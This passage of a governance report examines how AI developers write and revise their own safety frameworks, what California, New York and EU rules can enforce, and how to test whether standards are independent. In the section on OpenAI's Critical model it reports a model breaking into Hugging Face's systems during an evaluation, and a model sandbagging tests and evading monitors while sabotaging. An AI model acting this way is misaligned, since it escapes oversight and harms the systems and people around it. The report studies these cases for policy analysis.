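| February 2026 | Anthropic | Began publishing regular reports on the risks of all its models | Tighter |
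| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Added thresholds for less extreme dangers | Tighter |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Promised the full risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | Looser |

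Developers had sensible reasons for loosening some of their rules. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late under its first policy, and argued that the short interval between tests led to rushed work. It narrowed its security rule in May 2025, arguing that the few employees who could steal a model added little to the overall risk. But it made this change eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. A company that can change its own rule just before it has to comply will attract suspicion, even when the change is right.

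OpenAI's change to its rules for releasing risky models was smaller than Fortune (2025) made it sound. Fortune reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than "medium" risk, and would now consider releasing "high risk" ones with suitable precautions. But the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, and the new framework also requires safeguards before release. OpenAI more clearly loosened its rules by dropping persuasion from the framework. It said it would address that danger through its terms of service, including limits on using its models for political campaigns and lobbying.

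Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety rules was the most important change. The company had previously promised to keep its own models' risk acceptable even if competitors did not. It now separates what it plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research.

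In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, concluded that it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it would not keep. GovAI welcomed the new reports but noted that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

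Anthropic's rewritten policy still includes two promises to delay. If the company has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors can make such arguments, it will match their overall level of safety, even if that requires a delay. Neither promise applies if a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic feared when it rewrote the policy. In cases the promises do not cover, the company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

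OpenAI's clause about rivals lets it lower its own safeguards only if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and stay more protective than the rival. If the rival's safeguards stop 80% of attacks, OpenAI could in principle go from stopping 99% to stopping 85%. A third developer could then cite both companies as the new baseline.

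Google DeepMind reasons similarly but doesn't promise to announce an adjustment. Its framework treats the added risk of releasing a model as probably low if similar models are already public and have few safeguards. This is reasonable for one release, since withholding a model does little good if criminals can already use an equivalent. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the whole industry. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the latest version an improvement but found its governance section thin and its external accountability limited.

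### OpenAI's first Critical model

In the summer of 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A threshold in a framework like OpenAI's cannot trigger safeguards if the developer does not realise that a model is close to it.

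On 7 August, OpenAI decided that a model called Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company had written in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, still described the update as future work.

By then OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also begun monitoring its most capable models much more closely, which took about 20% on top of the computing power those models used. These measures delayed research and cost money, so the framework was more than publicity. But the breach also prompted the measures, and OpenAI might have taken many of them without a framework.

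OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra was Critical. The same post described the safeguards such a model needed and concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model two days later.

OpenAI wrote its promise to halt development and was the only party entitled to interpret it. Whether it kept the promise depends on the interpretation. It continued some smaller-scale work on Astra after deciding that the model might be Critical, and it restarted the large training run on 28 August. On a strict reading, it should have stopped all development until it had published its standard for Critical safeguards. The promise could also be read more leniently, as applying only once OpenAI had confirmed that Astra was Critical, and by then it had specified the safeguards.

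The evidence for releasing Astra was mixed. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, and other safeguards could catch some of the requests Astra didn't refuse. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face breach, with normal safeguards off, the predecessor tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra never did.

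OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When researchers told it to, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes evaded monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these results, but another decision-maker could have accepted them all and still asked for more work before release.

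### What California and New York can enforce

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework explaining how it defines thresholds, tests models against them, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. The developer must also describe how it manages catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments.

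The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a developer that fails to publish a framework, doesn't follow its own framework, conceals a reportable incident or makes materially false statements about its compliance. That maximum is about half what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers, and employees are often the only people who know that a company has broken a promise.

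The attorney general cannot reject a framework because its thresholds are too high or its safeguards too weak. A developer may also weaken its own framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

Suppose a developer's framework requires its models to refuse 95% of requests for help with biological weapons, and a new model refuses only 90%. If the developer releases the model anyway, it breaks the law. If it first lowers the requirement to 90%, it can release the model lawfully and publish its reasons later that month. Public embarrassment might deter a company from lowering the requirement, but a company with a vague framework wouldn't need to change it. The law therefore gives developers a reason to make weaker or vaguer commitments.

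The amended RAISE Act in New York works much the same way, though the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for violations after the first. The state's new oversight office should make it easier to notice when a company departs from its framework, but the law leaves the company's own thresholds in place.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in response to the new laws. It serves as the company's official framework under SB 53 and as a public summary of the one it must have under the EU code. OpenAI's legal department oversees revisions, and two boards receive the material changes. OpenAI (2026) explained that its older Preparedness Framework still covers practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic also addresses legal requirements in separate documents.

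Keeping voluntary promises in a separate document from the official framework could weaken enforcement. OpenAI's promise to halt development of Critical models appears in its Preparedness Framework but not in the newer, official framework. A prosecutor might argue that the two documents belong together, since the newer one refers to the older, or that a company misled the public about its voluntary promises. Either argument would be harder to win than a case about a clear rule in the official framework.

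The laws have nevertheless made OpenAI address risks that it had left out. Its official framework covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, whereas the threshold in its voluntary framework is thousands of deaths. The official framework also covers harmful manipulation, which the EU code includes and which OpenAI had largely removed from its own list in 2025. But it sets no capability levels for manipulation, though it sets three for each of the other risks. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks it can address the risk better by monitoring models after release.

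### The EU's code of practice

The EU had people outside the companies draft its code. The European Commission appointed 13 independent academics and other experts to chair the work, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, followed by the final code in July.

Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that developers had privileged access. The developers attended special workshops with the chairs, while most campaigners and academics had to rely on written comments and large online meetings. The Commission had announced the workshops in advance, explaining that the code was mainly addressed to developers and that other participants could see the minutes. The AI Act lets the Commission invite developers to help draw up codes, and gives civil society only a supporting role.

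Publishing the minutes addresses the criticism about secrecy better than the criticism about imbalance. A campaigner can read what a company told the chairs, but cannot question the company or reply before the chairs have heard its argument.

The second draft of the code would have required every developer of the most powerful models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third moved it to a list of further risks for them to consider. The final code requires a full assessment of four dangers: cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Campaigners blamed industry lobbying for the change. The drafters may also have thought the code should concentrate on dangers specific to the most powerful models, since much simpler software can discriminate too.

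The final code also kept a requirement for independent outside evaluation of the most powerful models. It exempts models similar to ones already shown to be safe, and developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator. Of the large American developers that signed, only xAI limited itself to the safety and security chapter.

Developers still choose their own thresholds under the code, but they have less freedom than in California. The code specifies the main dangers and requires developers to define measurable levels of risk. Signatories must also send the Commission their full frameworks and a report on each model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it can ask them to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model. It can also challenge a threshold it thinks is too lenient, which a California official could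 only criticise.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Developers also work on common practices through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum publishes reports on subjects such as testing for dangerous abilities, setting thresholds and using outside assessors, and helps members share information about threats.

Clear examples of a government adopting a Forum report as its own rule are hard to find, but the Forum can influence rules indirectly. SB 53 requires developers to explain how their frameworks incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The Forum represents the largest developers, so it is well placed to say what the industry's consensus is. Google DeepMind already lists the Forum's reports among the influences on its framework, and OpenAI draws on the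 Forum's feedback when it decides which dangers to track.

If official bodies later treat these practices as the normal standard of care, the companies will have helped write the benchmark they are judged against. Shared practices could still raise standards at the weaker companies if the Forum's members agree on the best practice among them rather than one they can all already meet.

### The conflict of interest, and the best defence

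The conflict of interest is clearest when a company decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. That decision should protect the people the model could harm, but the executives who make it also have an interest in releasing the model, which brings in revenue, attracts investors and keeps customers from moving to a rival. The safety staff who advise them depend on the same company for their salaries and often for shares. The company can also revise the rule after applying it.

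The best defence of letting developers write their own rules is that they know the systems and governments cannot keep up. Ball points out that developers change their models almost weekly, and that some legal thresholds based on computing power did not cover a new generation of reasoning models. Dickinson describes how American agencies have accumulated so many procedures that they often avoid writing or updating regulations, so a rule can outlast the technology it was written for.

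Anthropic's experience supports this argument. It revised its policy four times in the five months after February 2026, and twice had to redefine the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI research. It admitted that this threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". A statute with the February wording might have been out of date by July.

Other thresholds have been more stable. OpenAI published its definition of a Critical cyber threat in April 2025 and used the same definition to judge Astra in September 2026, so a government could have written it into a regulation. Designing the tests was harder. OpenAI feared that one set of problems had appeared in Astra's training, and had to build another from newly disclosed flaws. A regulator could set the threshold and leave the developer to design the tests, or let the developer propose both and keep the power to reject them.

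Neither Ball, who wants licensed private certifiers, nor Dickinson, who prefers general laws and the courts, concludes that companies should simply police themselves.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

American aviation shows what can go wrong when a regulator relies on a company's knowledge. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules for aircraft, but it lets manufacturers' employees check many parts of a design on its behalf. The reasons resemble those AI developers give. The manufacturer understands the aircraft best, and the agency could not hire enough engineers to do all the work itself.

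Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. The company made the software more powerful during development without making sure that everyone responsible at the FAA understood the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

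An investigation by the House transportation committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds and described the result as catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did checks for the FAA, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

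Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the 737 MAX required such training, so it had a reason to play down the new software.

Delegation can work. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while American air travel became extremely safe. After the crashes, Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the employees who act on its behalf and prohibited managers from interfering with them.

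### The nuclear industry's inspectors

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the usual example of successful self-regulation. American electricity companies founded it in 1979, months after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Its teams, which include engineers from other companies, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO shares the grades privately with the companies' chief executives, so they know which of their peers did poorly. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

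In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that the system worked because a serious accident at one plant could destroy public support for all of them. Companies therefore had a strong interest in one another's safety. Electricity companies also had local monopolies at the time, so they could share their problems without helping a competitor.

INPO still needed a government regulator behind it. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the problems fixed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant in 1987 after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a scathing letter to the company's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

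American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. They ran at less than 60% of capacity in 1980 and about 90% two decades later, partly because they had fewer unplanned shutdowns. INPO probably contributed, but the regulator had also tightened its rules, and stronger companies had bought some of the weaker plants. But both INPO and the government missed a large hole that acid had eaten in the reactor's lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which workers found in 2002.

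| | Boeing and the FAA | INPO | AI frameworks under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the safety rules | The government | The government, with stricter industry standards on top | The developer |
| Who checked compliance | Boeing employees, under FAA supervision | INPO, other companies' engineers and government inspectors | Mainly the developer |
| Competition between firms | Intense | Weak at first | Intense |
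| Who could stop an unsafe product or plant | The FAA, if it had the right information | The government regulator | The developer |

AI developers have more freedom under SB 53 than Boeing had, because they write their own safety rules as well as checking most of their own compliance. They also compete at least as hard as Boeing did. The Frontier Model Forum resembles INPO in its membership, but it does not send engineers from one developer to inspect and grade another, and members might be reluctant to show their rivals an unreleased model.

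AI developers may share some of the nuclear industry's fear of a disaster at any one company, because a catastrophe caused by one developer's model could bring severe restrictions on all of them. But smaller failures can help rivals. Customers who lose confidence in one AI developer can switch the same day, whereas a household in 1979 that distrusted its electricity company usually had no other supplier.

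## How can one test whether a safety standard is independent?

People who call a standard independent may mean that companies did not control the committee that wrote it, that the text does not simply follow companies' wishes, or that the standard protects the public. Each claim needs its own test. The committee's membership, for example, does not show whether the standard is strict, because company employees can write a strict one and outsiders can copy a weak one from a company's policy.

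One cannot judge a standard's quality by its author's employer alone. The same Microsoft employee edited both ISO/IEC 42001, which the European Commission judged unsuitable for the AI Act, and the work that became EN 18286. Company engineers sometimes know of a failure that nobody else has seen and can write a test that catches it. Independent authors might require a measurement that no laboratory can make reliably, or set a lenient limit because they have never seen the system fail.

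The make-up of a committee still affects what it recommends. In its report *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body on health, cites a review that found 22 studies of how panel members' professions affected their judgements. Doctors who performed a procedure tended to approve it for more kinds of case than other panel members did. They may have understood the procedure better or overvalued their own work.

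Asking the members of a standards body whether they are biased does not help much. In a survey that the Institute of Medicine cites, 7% of guideline authors thought their ties to industry had affected their own recommendations, but nearly 20% thought their co-authors' recommendations were subject to industry influence. Most tests of independence therefore use facts that outsiders can check, such as who voted and who paid them.

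### Rules about who takes part

Standards organisations have tried to balance interests for more than a century. The International Association for Testing Materials, founded in 1898, wanted its technical committees split almost equally between producers and consumers, according to *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021). The association had no legal power to enforce its standards, so both sides had to find them acceptable.

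The World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members negotiate the rules of international trade, adopted six principles for international standards in 2000:

- **Transparency:** organisations announce their work, publish drafts and consider comments.
- **Openness:** relevant bodies from every WTO member can take part.
- **Impartiality and consensus:** the process does not favour particular suppliers, countries or regions.
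- **Effectiveness and relevance:** standards meet real regulatory and market needs without distorting trade.
- **Coherence:** standards do not duplicate or contradict other international standards.
- **Development:** organisations help developing countries to take part.

These principles protect countries and suppliers from one another more than they protect the public from suppliers. If every large AI developer preferred the same weak test, a standard that adopted it would not favour any particular supplier or country. Baron and colleagues point out that the WTO decision encourages input from a wide range of interests but does not require a balance between them. In 2019 guidance, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) told national bodies not to use quotas, saying that technical fields differ too much for a general rule, but still told them to guard against dominance by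 any one group.

The guidelines for cooperation between CEN, CENELEC and the European Commission repeat the WTO's principles of openness and transparency. JTC 21 can follow both principles without naming its experts, because the transparency principle covers work plans and drafts rather than the people who write them.

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write American national standards. ANSI (2025) requires them to admit anyone with a direct and material interest, avoid undue financial barriers, respond to objections and hear appeals. Its benchmark for balance is that no single interest category, such as producers or users, should make up more than a third of the body that votes on a safety standard, or a majority of the body that votes on any other standard.

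The one-third limit fits a voting rule that ANSI gives as an example, in which at least two-thirds of those voting must approve a standard. In a committee of 30 with ten producers, the other 20 members have exactly the two-thirds needed to pass a standard that every producer opposes. With 11 producers, the other 19 members have only 63% of the votes, so the producers can block it. Ten producers can also block a standard if enough other members are absent. For example, if six of the 20 non-producers miss the vote, the remaining 14 have only 58% of the votes cast.

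A committee that exceeds the limit must try to recruit members from other categories, but the imbalance alone does not stop it from approving a standard. ANSI separately prohibits dominance, which it defines as using superior leverage, strength or representation to prevent fair consideration of other views. The organisation has to test for dominance only if an interested party complains in writing. A charity that left the committee because it could not afford to attend may never file a complaint.

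ANSI requires more disclosure than CEN and CENELEC. Interested parties can ask for the affiliation and interest category of every member of the voting body. For members who serve as individuals, they can also ask for the names of any sponsors, meaning organisations that pay specifically for that person's standards work. A company that pays a consultant for other projects would not count as a sponsor. Members must disclose wider funding so that the organisation can classify them, but the rules do not entitle outsiders to that information.

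A company can also follow a committee's rules and still defeat their purpose. In 1980, an American fire-safety association considered allowing plastic pipe for protecting electrical wiring (conduit) in a code that many governments adopt as law. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The association dismissed an appeal because the steel companies had not broken its rules.

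Allied Tube, one of the steel companies, lost an antitrust case that reached the Supreme Court in 1988. Baron and colleagues quote the Court's warning against "stacking the private standard-setting body" with people who share an economic interest in restraining competition. The packed meeting showed who controlled the vote, but not whether opponents of plastic conduit were right that it was dangerous in a fire.

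The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has no formal balance rule. It charges no membership fee and argues that openness produces enough balance. Baron and colleagues consider the approach effective. They disclose that Contreras has been the IETF's lawyer and that Baron's research centre has received money from Qualcomm, a chipmaker with staff on JTC 21. Openness probably works less well where taking part is a full-time job, which is how a trade union representative described JTC 21.

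### Rules about conflicts of interest

ANSI classifies members by the interest they represent, whereas the Institute of Medicine looks at what each person stands to gain. Its 2011 rules for panels that write clinical guidelines include these requirements:

- Before selection, candidates disclose their financial, intellectual and institutional interests. Members then explain to the panel how those interests could affect its work.
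- Members sell investments that the recommendations could affect, and stay off the advisory boards of affected companies.
- Members with conflicts make up no more than a minority of the panel, and the chair and any co-chairs have none.
- Funders play no part in writing the guideline.

The Institute of Medicine accepted that the people who know most about a subject often have conflicts of interest. It recommended that such people advise a panel or review its drafts, but generally not join it. For an AI standard, a developer's engineers could explain why a test gives misleading results, but people without a stake in the answer would set the pass mark. The EU's code of practice partly followed this model, since independent academics chaired the drafting and developers gave advice.

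The rules also cover people outside industry. A researcher who has published an argument for a particular safety threshold has an intellectual conflict when a panel considers that threshold. A campaigner also has a conflict if a recommendation would strengthen their professional group. Panels that excluded everyone with a strong opinion might have nobody left who understood the subject. This is one reason the Institute of Medicine allows a minority of conflicted members.

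A conflict of interest can give reason to doubt a standard without showing whether the doubt is justified. This happened with guidelines for treating severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their main funder, the drug company Eli Lilly, sold a sepsis drug called Xigris, and many members of the guideline panel had ties to the company. Critics said the panel undervalued studies of standard treatments and failed to address the drug's side effects. The panel and the company replied that the recommendations relied on high-quality trials. A new trial eventually settled the question by finding that Xigris did not improve survival, and Eli Lilly withdrew the drug in October 2011.

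An organisation can have a conflict-of-interest policy that falls short of recognised standards. *Analysis of conflict of interest policies among organizations producing clinical practice guidelines* (Brems, Davis and Clayton, 2021) examined 46 organisations that had each published at least five guidelines in 2018 and 2019. Of these, 36 had a public policy on conflicts of interest in guideline writing, but only one policy met all seven of the Institute of Medicine standards it was checked against.

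The researchers then compared the policies with the conflicts that guideline authors had declared, using five guidelines from each organisation. Sixteen organisations limited conflicted members to a minority, and 12 of them broke that limit at least once. Ten of the 15 that banned conflicted chairs broke the ban. Brems and colleagues counted every declared conflict, including some that an organisation might have judged irrelevant, so a few of these breaches may be harmless. They could not count undeclared conflicts. A test of independence should therefore examine who served on the committee as well as the organisation's policy.

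### The balance test applied to JTC 21

ANSI's rules do not bind JTC 21, but they provide a benchmark for the 143 people whom Corporate Europe Observatory linked to the committee, mainly through LinkedIn. A one-third limit would allow at most 47 of them in any interest category. The table shows the result when all companies are counted as one category, and how it could change if the full committee had exactly 200 members.

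| Who counts | Members | Share | Compared with one-third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company employees | 54 of 143 | 38% | Above |
| Company employees and consultants | 78 of 143 | 55% | Above |
| Company employees, if none of the 57 missing members works for a company | 54 of 200 | 27% | Below |
| Company employees, if all 57 missing members work for companies | 111 of 200 | 56% | Above |

Among the members the observatory identified, the share who work for companies exceeds ANSI's one-third limit even without the consultants. With the consultants, it also exceeds the one-half limit that ANSI uses for other standards. But the share on the full committee could be below one-third if few of the unidentified members work for companies. With 200 members, the limit would be 66, so the committee would exceed it if at least 13 of the 57 unidentified members work for companies.

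The result also depends on how one classifies the companies. ANSI normally separates producers from users, and some of the 54 may work for businesses that buy AI systems rather than sell them. If seven did, only 47 would be producers, which is within the limit. ANSI prohibits organisations from inventing categories to avoid the limit, but a hospital group that buys diagnostic software does have different interests from the company that sells it.

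A more basic problem is that ANSI's limit applies to the people who vote. In JTC 21, those are the national standards bodies. Suppose there are ten countries, each with one vote and a committee of 20 people who decide by majority. The following two cases give opposite answers about who has control:

| Company members on each committee | Company share of all 200 members | National votes companies control |
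|---|---|---|
| 11 on six committees, 4 on the other four | 41% | 6 of 10 |
| 9 on six committees, 20 on the other four | 67% | 4 of 10 |

Real national committees seek consensus rather than deciding by majority vote, so a company majority does not guarantee control. But the example shows why the balance test should be applied to each national committee. The Dutch, French and British committees have industry majorities, which put them well above one-third if those members all belong to one interest category. Most other national bodies do not publish their members, so outsiders cannot do the calculation for JTC 21 as a whole.

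Even an accurate count of votes would not show who influenced the draft. National bodies vote on a text that a few people may have written, and skilled participants can change how others vote. One JTC 21 expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that a delegate could abstain in a way that led everyone else to object. The company share of the 143 people is a good reason to examine the committee's standards closely, but it does not prove that companies controlled them.

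### Comparing the standard with company submissions

Companies can get their own text into a standard at the start of drafting. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company with an internal policy on the subject can submit it, and if the committee uses that policy, the company finds the standard easier to meet.

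One way to look for such borrowing is to divide the standard into overlapping sequences of five words and see how many also appear in a company's submission. For example, the sentence "The provider shall test the system annually" contains three of them:

- the provider shall test the
- provider shall test the system
- shall test the system annually

Searching for five-word matches excludes most accidental overlaps in common phrases such as "in order to" but still finds borrowed half-sentences.

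Suppose a section of a standard has 404 words and therefore 400 five-word sequences. If 120 of them appear in a company's submission, the overlap is 120 ÷ 400, or 30%. This number means little without a comparison, because people who write about the same subject use some of the same phrases. If unrelated documents of similar length contain 5% of the sequences, one would expect about 20 matches. The company's submission has 100 more, which suggests that the texts share a source.

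Some of the extra matches may occur because the standard and the submission both quote the AI Act, especially long phrases such as "health, safety and fundamental rights". To correct for this, a researcher can remove every sequence that appears in the Act. Suppose 90 of the standard's 400 sequences come from the Act, and 70 of those are also in the company's submission. That leaves 50 matches out of 310, or 16%. The researcher then has to remove the same sequences from the comparison with unrelated documents.

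The texts may also share an older source. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, 35% of CEN's standards at the end of 2023 were direct adoptions of ISO standards. If a company and JTC 21 both copied a paragraph from an international standard, the overlap would not show that the company gave JTC 21 the paragraph. But the company could have helped write the international standard, so that standard's history may need checking too.

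Researchers need dates to show who copied whom, because a company that comments on a published draft will often repeat the draft's words. Only wording that appeared in the company's document first can have come from the company. Researchers should also run the same comparison on submissions from consumer groups, unions and academics. If those submissions overlap with the standard just as much, the committee may have borrowed useful wording from everyone.

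The method also misses a lot of influence. A company might write, "Providers should review their risk register once a year", and the committee might turn this into "Every twelve months, the company re-examines its list of risks". The requirement is the same, but the two sentences share no five-word sequence. Changing every fifth word in a long passage would also remove all the matches, even though anyone comparing the two versions would recognise the copying.

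Looser matching can catch copied sentences with a few altered words. When Tran and colleagues checked how well a language model had extracted citations, they counted two strings as a near match if they were at least 85% similar, based on how many characters one would have to change. A similar rule would produce more false alarms than stricter matching, and only a careful reader can reliably recognise an idea that someone has fully rewritten.

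The most valuable changes can be very small. Replacing "shall" with "should" turns a binding requirement into a recommendation, but affects at most five of the 400 sequences. A company could therefore get the change it most wanted while the overlap stayed near zero. Preference attainment, which compares what a company asked for with what it got, detects such changes better.

Tran and colleagues report that computer analyses of large numbers of public comments have found at best weak links between commenters' requests and the content of final rules. This may be because companies had little influence on those rules, or because the methods missed the influence they had.

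Outsiders cannot run the five-word test on JTC 21's standards, because CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to participating organisations. CEN and CENELEC could run the test themselves and publish the results without releasing the documents. The test is easier to use on American agency rules, because the public comments and final rules are both available.

### Copied text in the glyphosate assessment

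Glyphosate is a weedkiller that the American company Monsanto sold as Roundup. When its manufacturers applied to renew its EU approval, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) assessed its health effects. BfR reviewed more than 300 studies and 900 other publications, and concluded that the available data did not show that glyphosate caused cancer. The European Food Safety Authority used BfR's assessment as a central document when advising the European Commission.

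A cross-party group of members of the European Parliament commissioned a comparison of the German report with the manufacturers' application, according to *EU glyphosate approval was based on plagiarised Monsanto text, report finds* (Neslen, 2019). The resulting *Detailed Expert Report on Plagiarism and superordinated Copy Paste* (Weber and Burtscher-Schaden, 2019) classified 50.1% of the content of certain chapters as plagiarism, according to the passage quoted in *Plagiarism allegation likely to spur activist challenges of EU approval* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2019). Those chapters dealt with published studies of glyphosate's health risks, so the figure does not mean that BfR copied half of the whole assessment.

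Weber and Burtscher-Schaden also reported that BfR had copied the manufacturers' explanation of how they evaluated published studies and presented it as its own method. This is more troubling than copying a description of an experiment, because two honest scientists might describe the doses given to rats in almost the same words. Readers rely on an agency's account of its method to learn how it decided which studies to trust. If the manufacturers wrote that account, readers cannot tell from the report whether the agency made its own judgement.

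BfR's *Glyphosate assessment* rejected the claim that BfR had copied the application without checking it. BfR explained that some shared text is normal because the legal procedure requires authorities to assess the applicants' dossier and does not provide for them to run their own experiments. In 2019, BfR added that the report was an in-house draft that had gone through several peer reviews and a public consultation, according to Seed World's *European Assessment Of Glyphosate Is Quality-Assured And Independent*. Members of the European Parliament who had commissioned the comparison objected to this response in the *Open letter from Maria Noichl, Member of the European Parliament, to BfR*.

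BfR's defence explains why its report contained the manufacturers' words, but not why BfR presented some of them as its own. An agency can avoid this problem by putting company text in quotation marks and adding its own assessment underneath. A five-word comparison would not distinguish labelled quotations from hidden copying, so a researcher has to count them separately.

The copying did not show that glyphosate causes cancer. In 2015, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as "probably carcinogenic", while EU authorities reached a different conclusion and have since renewed its approval. Resolving that disagreement requires examining the studies. Burtscher-Schaden worked for an Austrian environmental group that campaigned against glyphosate, which was a conflict of interest, but anyone can check the comparison by placing the two documents side by side.

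### Testing what the standard does

The most direct way to test a standard's quality is to examine what it requires and what happens when companies follow it. This can be done without knowing who wrote the standard.

**Does every legal duty have a matching clause?** The AI Act lists 13 elements that a quality-management system must include, such as procedures for testing, data management and reporting serious incidents. A reviewer can list each element beside the matching clause of the standard to see which elements the standard leaves out.

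A weak clause can do more harm than a missing one because of the presumption of conformity. If the Commission accepts a standard with a weak clause on incident reporting, authorities must presume that a company following that clause meets the Act's duty, whereas the company would have to show this some other way if the standard left incident reporting out.

The reviewer should also check whether each clause is binding. An expert who worked on both the international and European committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that lobbying by technology companies often limited international AI standards to recommendations. JTC 21's draft standard on bias, for example, only recommends real-world testing, so a table that marked such testing as "covered" would be misleading.

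**How much did companies have to change?** Suppose a standard has 40 requirements, and the largest developer already meets 36 of them when the standard is adopted. That company has little to change. If a typical smaller rival meets only 20, complying will cost the rival more, as Stigler's theory would predict of a rule that large companies wanted.

The same numbers could arise innocently if the largest developer had the best safety practices and the committee sensibly asked everyone else to adopt them. A reviewer needs to know whether those practices reduce harm and whether the four requirements that the developer did not meet are important. One new requirement to withhold a dangerous model could matter more than 36 about keeping records. Timing can also mislead, since a company may change its practices while a standard is still in draft.

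One test is who sets the thresholds. A standard can specify them, or leave them to a regulator or the company. The draft bias standard leaves them to the company, which must choose its thresholds before running the tests but can still choose loose ones.

Letting a company set its own threshold can be reasonable if products differ widely, as long as someone else can reject the choice. The European Commission can challenge a lenient threshold under the EU's code of practice, but California's attorney general cannot under SB 53.

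**Could an outsider repeat the test?** Suppose a standard lets a hiring program's selection rates for men and women differ by at most five percentage points, but doesn't say how many applications to test. The program's true selection rates are 30% for men and 27% for women, so it should pass.

Because small samples vary so much, a laboratory that tests 100 men and 100 women would wrongly fail the program more than 40% of the time, while one that tests 10,000 of each would do so about one time in a thousand. A company could run several small tests and report one that it passed. To prevent this, the standard has to specify the sample size, how to choose the applications, which version of the program to test and how many attempts to allow.

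The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards already calls for reproducible tests. A practical check would be to give two laboratories the same product and standard, without letting them consult each other or the company. If one passes the product and the other fails it, the standard is too vague. If both need private data from the company, the verdict depends on the company supplying the right data. Even if the laboratories agree, the test may not measure anything important.

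The most important question, and the hardest to answer, is whether companies that comply with a standard have fewer incidents. Nobody appears to have shown this for any AI safety standard. EN 18286 had been in legal effect for less than two months in early December 2026, so there had been little time to find out.

Comparing incidents at companies that follow a standard with incidents at companies that don't could easily give the wrong answer. Careful companies may adopt the standard first, and they would have had fewer incidents even without it. Companies that follow the standard may also look harder for incidents and report more of them, which would make the standard appear harmful. Incident totals also rise with use, so researchers need to compare rates among similar systems with similar numbers of users. They could learn more if a standard took effect at different times in different places,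 because they could then compare changes over the same period in places with and without it.

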